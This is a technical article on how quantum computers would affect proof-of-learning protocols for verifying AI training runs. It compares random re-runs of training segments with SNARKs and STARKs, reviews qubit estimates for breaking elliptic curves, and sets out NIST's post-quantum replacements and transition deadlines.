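Re-running a segment doesn't rely on any problem being hard to solve, and the chance of sampling a false segment doesn't depend on the prover's computing power. If 100 of 10,000 segments are false, 300 random re-runs have a 95% chance of catching at least one, even if the prover has a quantum computer. This requires only a binding commitment, a random choice of segments that the prover cannot predict, and false segments that fail when the verifier re-runs them.

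A quantum computer might help a forger with the last condition. A developer searching for a substitute batch that hides a photograph could in principle use Grover's algorithm to cut M attempts to about √M. But each attempt would be a complete gradient calculation on an error-corrected quantum computer, which would do ordinary arithmetic far more slowly than a GPU. A developer that would otherwise need 10,000 attempts would need only about 100, but each would probably take much more than 100 times as long. Fang and colleagues left open whether a valid record can be forged with less computation. That is a question in learning theory, and Shor's algorithm is not relevant to it.

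### Draws that the prover makes from its own hash

The guarantee fails if the prover derives the random choice of segments from its own Merkle root, because it can then change a harmless byte and draw again until it gets segments that suit it.

In the example above, a draw of 300 segments fails to catch a false record 4.7% of the time. The prover therefore needs about 21 attempts on average to find such a draw, which takes a fraction of a second. Grover's algorithm would find one in three iterations more than 99% of the time, but this hardly matters when 21 attempts are so quick.

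To keep retries from succeeding, the verifier has to make escape too unlikely to happen in any feasible number of attempts. Cryptographers commonly aim to make an attack take 2¹²⁸ operations, which requires an escape chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ against an ordinary computer. Grover's algorithm would find such an escape in about 2⁶⁴ iterations, so the same margin against a quantum prover requires a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The table shows how much of the run the verifier has to repeat when 100 of the 10,000 segments are false.

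| Chance that a draw misses every false segment | Attempts on ordinary computers | Grover iterations | Segments to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 21 | 3 | 300 (3%) |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | about 2²⁰ | 2,410 (24%) |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | about 2⁴⁰ | 4,240 (42%) |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ | about 2⁶⁴ | 5,850 (59%) |
| 2⁻²⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ | about 2¹²⁸ | 8,260 (83%) |

For the trillion-weight run in the previous section, which took $56 million of computing, the re-runs would cost about $33 million at 2⁻¹²⁸ and $46 million at 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the prover could not influence the draw, they would cost $1.7 million.

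The strictest row may be stricter than necessary. Grover's iterations have to run one after another, and splitting the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. At a microsecond each, 2⁶⁴ iterations would take one machine more than half a million years. Żarski and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards institute, still approves the AES-128 cipher, which an attacker could break in about the same number of steps. A verifier that accepts this margin can stop at 59%, which is still about 20 times the work of an honest random draw.

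Re-running more random segments works well only against large frauds. If half the segments are false, each draw has a one-half chance of missing them, so the fraud escapes 128 re-runs with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and 256 re-runs with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. But the forger chooses how much to falsify, and if it falsifies a single segment, only re-running every segment can bring its chance of escape below one in 10,000.

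Spreading the draws through the run doesn't help if the prover can compute them. In Liu and Sharma's Witnesses system, a prover with 300 false steps should escape the 1% checks about 5% of the time. If the recorder's hash didn't include a secret, the prover could compute each draw itself, change any false step that drew a challenge and try again. It would escape every time after redoing about three of the 300 steps.

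That secret may be exposed to a quantum computer. The recorder signs with one-time keys, each derived from the one before, and the tape contains the matching public keys. In Liu and Sharma's design, the secrets in the hashes also depend on this chain of keys. They do not name a signature scheme, but if it used elliptic curves, a quantum computer could work out one signing key from its public key during the run. The prover might then derive the later keys and predict the remaining challenges, unless the recorder also used a secret from elsewhere. Liu and Sharma's proofs do not cover this case because they assume an attacker limited to ordinary probabilistic computation.

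Self-derived randomness is safer when every new attempt requires new training. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so a developer that wants a different order has to restart training. A developer could repeat a draw made after training without retraining, so that draw should come from the verifier, or from public randomness that appears after the developer has committed, as in OVIG and the design by Nguyen and colleagues.

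An outsider who checks the audit years later also needs to know that the random value is genuine. If a public beacon signs its values with an elliptic-curve key, anyone who later breaks the key could forge a value that selects convenient segments. The verifier can prevent this by recording the value when it appears and including it in a hash-based timestamp.

### What re-running gains over SNARKs and over STARKs

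In a common kind of pairing-based SNARK, the trusted setup generates a secret number s and publishes the points s·G, s²·G and so on, where G is a fixed point on the curve. The prover uses these points to commit to its calculation. Anyone who knows s can make a false commitment pass the check, and a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate s from G and s·G. Many provers may share the same setup, so one successful calculation could undermine every later proof that relies on it. A proof would then be credible only if it could be reliably dated to before such computers existed.

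STARKs avoid this because they rely on the same kind of hash commitment as re-running. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* proves that an interactive protocol of this type remains sound against quantum provers if the hash function is collapsing. In practice, STARK provers usually derive the queries from their own hashes, which was very risky for re-running. They can do this safely because the encoding spreads a single error over a large share of the positions. If each query misses an error half the time, 128 queries all miss it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The prover can double the number of queries to allow for Grover's algorithm, which makes the proof longer, whereas a verifier that re-runs training would have to repeat another quarter of the run.

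| | Re-running with an outside draw | Pairing-based SNARK | STARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the prover | A collision-resistant and collapsing hash | Elliptic curves and a secret that nobody kept | A collision-resistant and collapsing hash |
| Effect of Shor's algorithm | None | Forged proofs | None |
| Effect of Grover's algorithm | Negligible | Minor by comparison | The prover needs more queries |
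| One false segment among 10,000, with 300 re-runs | Caught 3% of the time | Caught if the proof covers the whole run | Caught if the proof covers the whole run |
| Extra work for the prover | Hashing and storage | Roughly 1,000 times the training or more | Also many times the training |

Avoiding SNARKs makes a protocol more resistant to quantum attack only if the alternative is a SNARK that relies on elliptic curves. The checkpoint hashes are no safer than a STARK's commitments. Compared with a STARK, re-running random segments requires much less work from the prover but is much less likely to catch small frauds.

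Re-running segments needs slightly weaker assumptions than the usual form of STARK. In that form, the prover generates its own queries with a hash, and the security argument relies on modeling the hash as a perfectly random function. Re-running doesn't need this idealization because the verifier picks the segments at random. The difference disappears if the verifier also sends the STARK's queries.

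Avoiding SNARKs can make training data and weights more vulnerable to later exposure by quantum computers. Many pairing-based SNARKs can hide the prover's weights and data without relying on any hard problem, so someone who stores such a proof today will learn nothing about them from it later, whatever computer they have. Re-running requires the prover to send actual checkpoints to the verifier, usually over a network. An eavesdropper could record the encrypted transfer and decrypt it once quantum computers are capable enough, if the encryption is not quantum-resistant. A forger with a quantum computer could fake new pairing-based proofs, but the old ones would still hide the weights and data.

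Compressing a STARK can also remove its protection against quantum attacks. STARKs are relatively large, so some systems compress them by using a pairing-based SNARK to prove that the STARK is valid. A verifier that sees only the compressed proof depends on elliptic curves again. Developers who use a zkVM, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, would need to check what kind of final proof it produces.

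### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. Estimates of an attack usually give the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. Toffoli gates are three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time. Most of the recent estimates are for secp256k1, the elliptic curve used for signatures in Bitcoin and Ethereum.

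These estimates have fallen quickly without any change in the hardware. In 2017, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), Roetteler and colleagues estimated that the attack needed about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that it needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They calculated that fewer than half a million physical qubits would be enough, and Żarski and colleagues give the running time as minutes. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published only a cryptographic proof of the circuits' size. Three months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) described openly published circuits for the main step of the attack, with similar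 numbers of qubits and gates.

*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into shorter runs. One error in a logical qubit can spoil a run, so a shorter run can tolerate a higher error rate. The paper starts from a design by Häner and colleagues that uses about 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates in one run and succeeds about 86% of the time. The paper's design needs 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. An ordinary computer then combines the results to find the key.

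| Estimate for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roetteler and colleagues (2017) | 2,330 | 230 billion | 1 |
| Babbush and colleagues (March 2026) | 1,200 or 1,450 | 90 or 70 million | 1 |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39.3 million | 1, sometimes repeated |
| Guang and colleagues (November 2026) | 1,246 | 11.9 million | 102 |

Measured as qubits times gates, the largest run in Guang and colleagues' design is 3.87 times smaller than the one in Häner and colleagues' design. But the new design's 102 runs together are almost nine times as large as three runs of the older design, which find a key more than 99% of the time. The error rate still has to be well below one in 15 billion for each qubit and gate. Guang and colleagues simulated 563 complete attacks on secp256k1, and every one recovered the key. These simulations tested the method but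 not a real quantum computer, because they sampled what an ideal one would output and modelled its failures.

Existing machines are far smaller. *Quantum Horizon* lists processors with 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and demonstrations with at most about a hundred logical ones. By Babbush and colleagues' estimate, an attacker would need roughly 400 times as many physical qubits and much better control over them. Other estimates are far higher, such as Webber and colleagues' 2022 calculation that breaking the curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits.

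Pairing-based SNARKs use different curves from secp256k1, which is one of the easier curves to attack because its prime allows unusually simple arithmetic. Some pairing curves have 381-bit coordinates instead of 256-bit ones. If the number of qubits needed grows in proportion, attacking them would take about 50% more qubits, which would delay an attack only a little. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, is also vulnerable. Żarski and colleagues cite estimates by Gidney that fewer than a million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit key in under a week, compared with 20 million qubits in an earlier estimate.

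Nobody knows when a suitable machine will exist. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that some industry leaders, including Google, say one could exist as early as 2029, while many experts expect one in the 2030s.

### What stays exposed when the prover re-runs nothing but hashes

Two parts of the proof-of-learning protocol are exposed to quantum attack, the prover's signature and the encryption of the record it sends to the verifier. Jia and colleagues let the prover publish either the proof or only its signature on a public ledger. If the encrypted record is public, anyone can copy it today, and someone with a quantum computer could later calculate the verifier's private key and read every checkpoint, including the final weights.

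A thief could then also claim to have trained the model. The protocol assumes that only the real trainer knows the intermediate checkpoints, but the thief would now have all of them. If the original timestamp was just a signature from a timestamping service, the thief could forge an earlier one and present the owner's record as its own. Every re-run would succeed because the training was genuine. Publishing only a hash of the record prevents the thief from getting the checkpoints, and using a timestamp that does not depend on a signature prevents the thief from backdating the claim.

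A forger with a future quantum computer could not change a decision that a court or customer has already made, but could forge a signature on a false, backdated record and reopen the dispute. Encrypted data is at risk as soon as somebody copies it, because they can keep the copy and decrypt it later. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A frontier model's weights may lose most of their value within a few years, but personal or confidential training data that the verifier receives can remain sensitive for decades.

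Protocols that keep records on a blockchain depend on the security of its signatures. In OVIG, the provider posts its Merkle roots and its deposit on a chain. If the chain still used elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could post a commitment in the provider's name or take the deposit. Entries from before the attack would be safer, because each block contains the hash of the previous one and many people keep copies.

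Attestation keys are harder to replace than software, since a software update may not be able to change a key built into the chip. In AFTune, the processor proves which program it ran by signing with a key that its maker has certified. Schemes of this kind have commonly used elliptic curves. Anyone who calculated the private key could sign a statement that the processor had re-run a segment when it had done nothing. Shavit's monitoring system avoids part of the problem because the chip can store its hashes in protected memory for inspectors to read, so it doesn't have to sign them. But the system also relies on the chipmaker's signature to keep out altered firmware, and an attacker who could forge that signature could install a version that logs nothing.

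### Replacements and deadlines

NIST published standards for the exposed functions in August 2024. They run on ordinary computers.

| Standard | Method | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 (ML-KEM) | Sets up a shared secret key, using lattices | The public-key step when the prover encrypts a record or sends a checkpoint |
| FIPS 204 (ML-DSA) | Signatures, using lattices | The prover's signature on its record, and chip attestation |
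| FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA) | Signatures, using only hashes | Signatures that must remain credible for decades |

Lattices are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA rests on the difficulty of certain problems about them. No efficient quantum method for these problems is known, but confidence in newer schemes can change quickly. Żarski and colleagues mention HAWK, a lattice-based signature that had reached the third round of a separate NIST competition. Its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after researchers found a much faster way to recover its keys. HAWK was never a standard, and its failure does not break ML-DSA. It is still a reason to prefer SLH-DSA for a training record, because SLH-DSA relies only on a secure hash function, which the protocol already needs.

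Hash-based signatures are long, but they add very little to the size of a training record. The shortest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. A proof-of-learning record needs only one signature, while its checkpoints take up gigabytes or terabytes.

Witnesses signs every step, so signature length matters more there. But its recorder already uses each key only once, which allows a simpler kind of hash-based signature. The signer publishes hashes of secret values and signs a message by revealing values that depend on the message. With 256-bit hashes, each signature in a common version takes about 2 kilobytes, so 100,000 steps would add roughly 200 megabytes to the tape. XMSS and LMS, two other NIST-approved schemes, collect many one-time keys under a single Merkle root. The US National Security Agency requires one of them for signing firmware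 in national security systems, and Shavit's chips would also need signed firmware.

Timestamps can also work without signatures. A dating service combines the hashes of many documents into a Merkle tree and publishes the root where many independent parties will keep it, such as in a newspaper or a widely copied ledger. Each owner keeps the path from their document to the root. To backdate a document, a forger would need a different file that leads to an old root, which is a preimage problem, and there is no secret key to steal. Someone with an old elliptic-curve signature can hash and timestamp it this way now, to show later that it existed before anyone could have forged it.

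The prover should replace encryption first, because a later change cannot protect encrypted checkpoints that somebody has already copied. This is also the easiest part, because only the public-key step needs replacing. That step delivers a key for an ordinary cipher such as AES-256, which Grover's algorithm does not threaten in practice. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organizations can easily change key exchange now, while signatures are harder to change. OpenSSH 10.0, a widely used program for secure file transfer, already combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method by default, so an attacker would have to break both.

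Official timetables do not require replacing the hash commitments. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing vulnerable methods. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the plan does not require agencies to replace approved symmetric methods that offer at least 128 bits of security.

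| Authority | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Discourage elliptic-curve and RSA methods, which users may keep at their own risk | After 2030 |
| NIST | Prohibit them under its standards | After 2035 |
| US government | Replace key exchange in the most sensitive federal systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US government | Replace signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| European Union | Start the transition in every member state | End of 2026 |
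| European Union | Finish it for high-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| European Union | Move as many other systems as feasible | 2035 |

These rules do not bind most AI developers directly, and the two US deadlines for sensitive systems exclude national security systems. The rules still matter for training records, which may be needed to settle a dispute or support a treaty many years after the run. According to Help Net Security, earlier changes of cryptographic standards took 10 to 20 years. A developer that signs a record with an elliptic curve in 2026 may need a court to trust it after 2035, when NIST's standards will no longer allow new elliptic-curve signatures.
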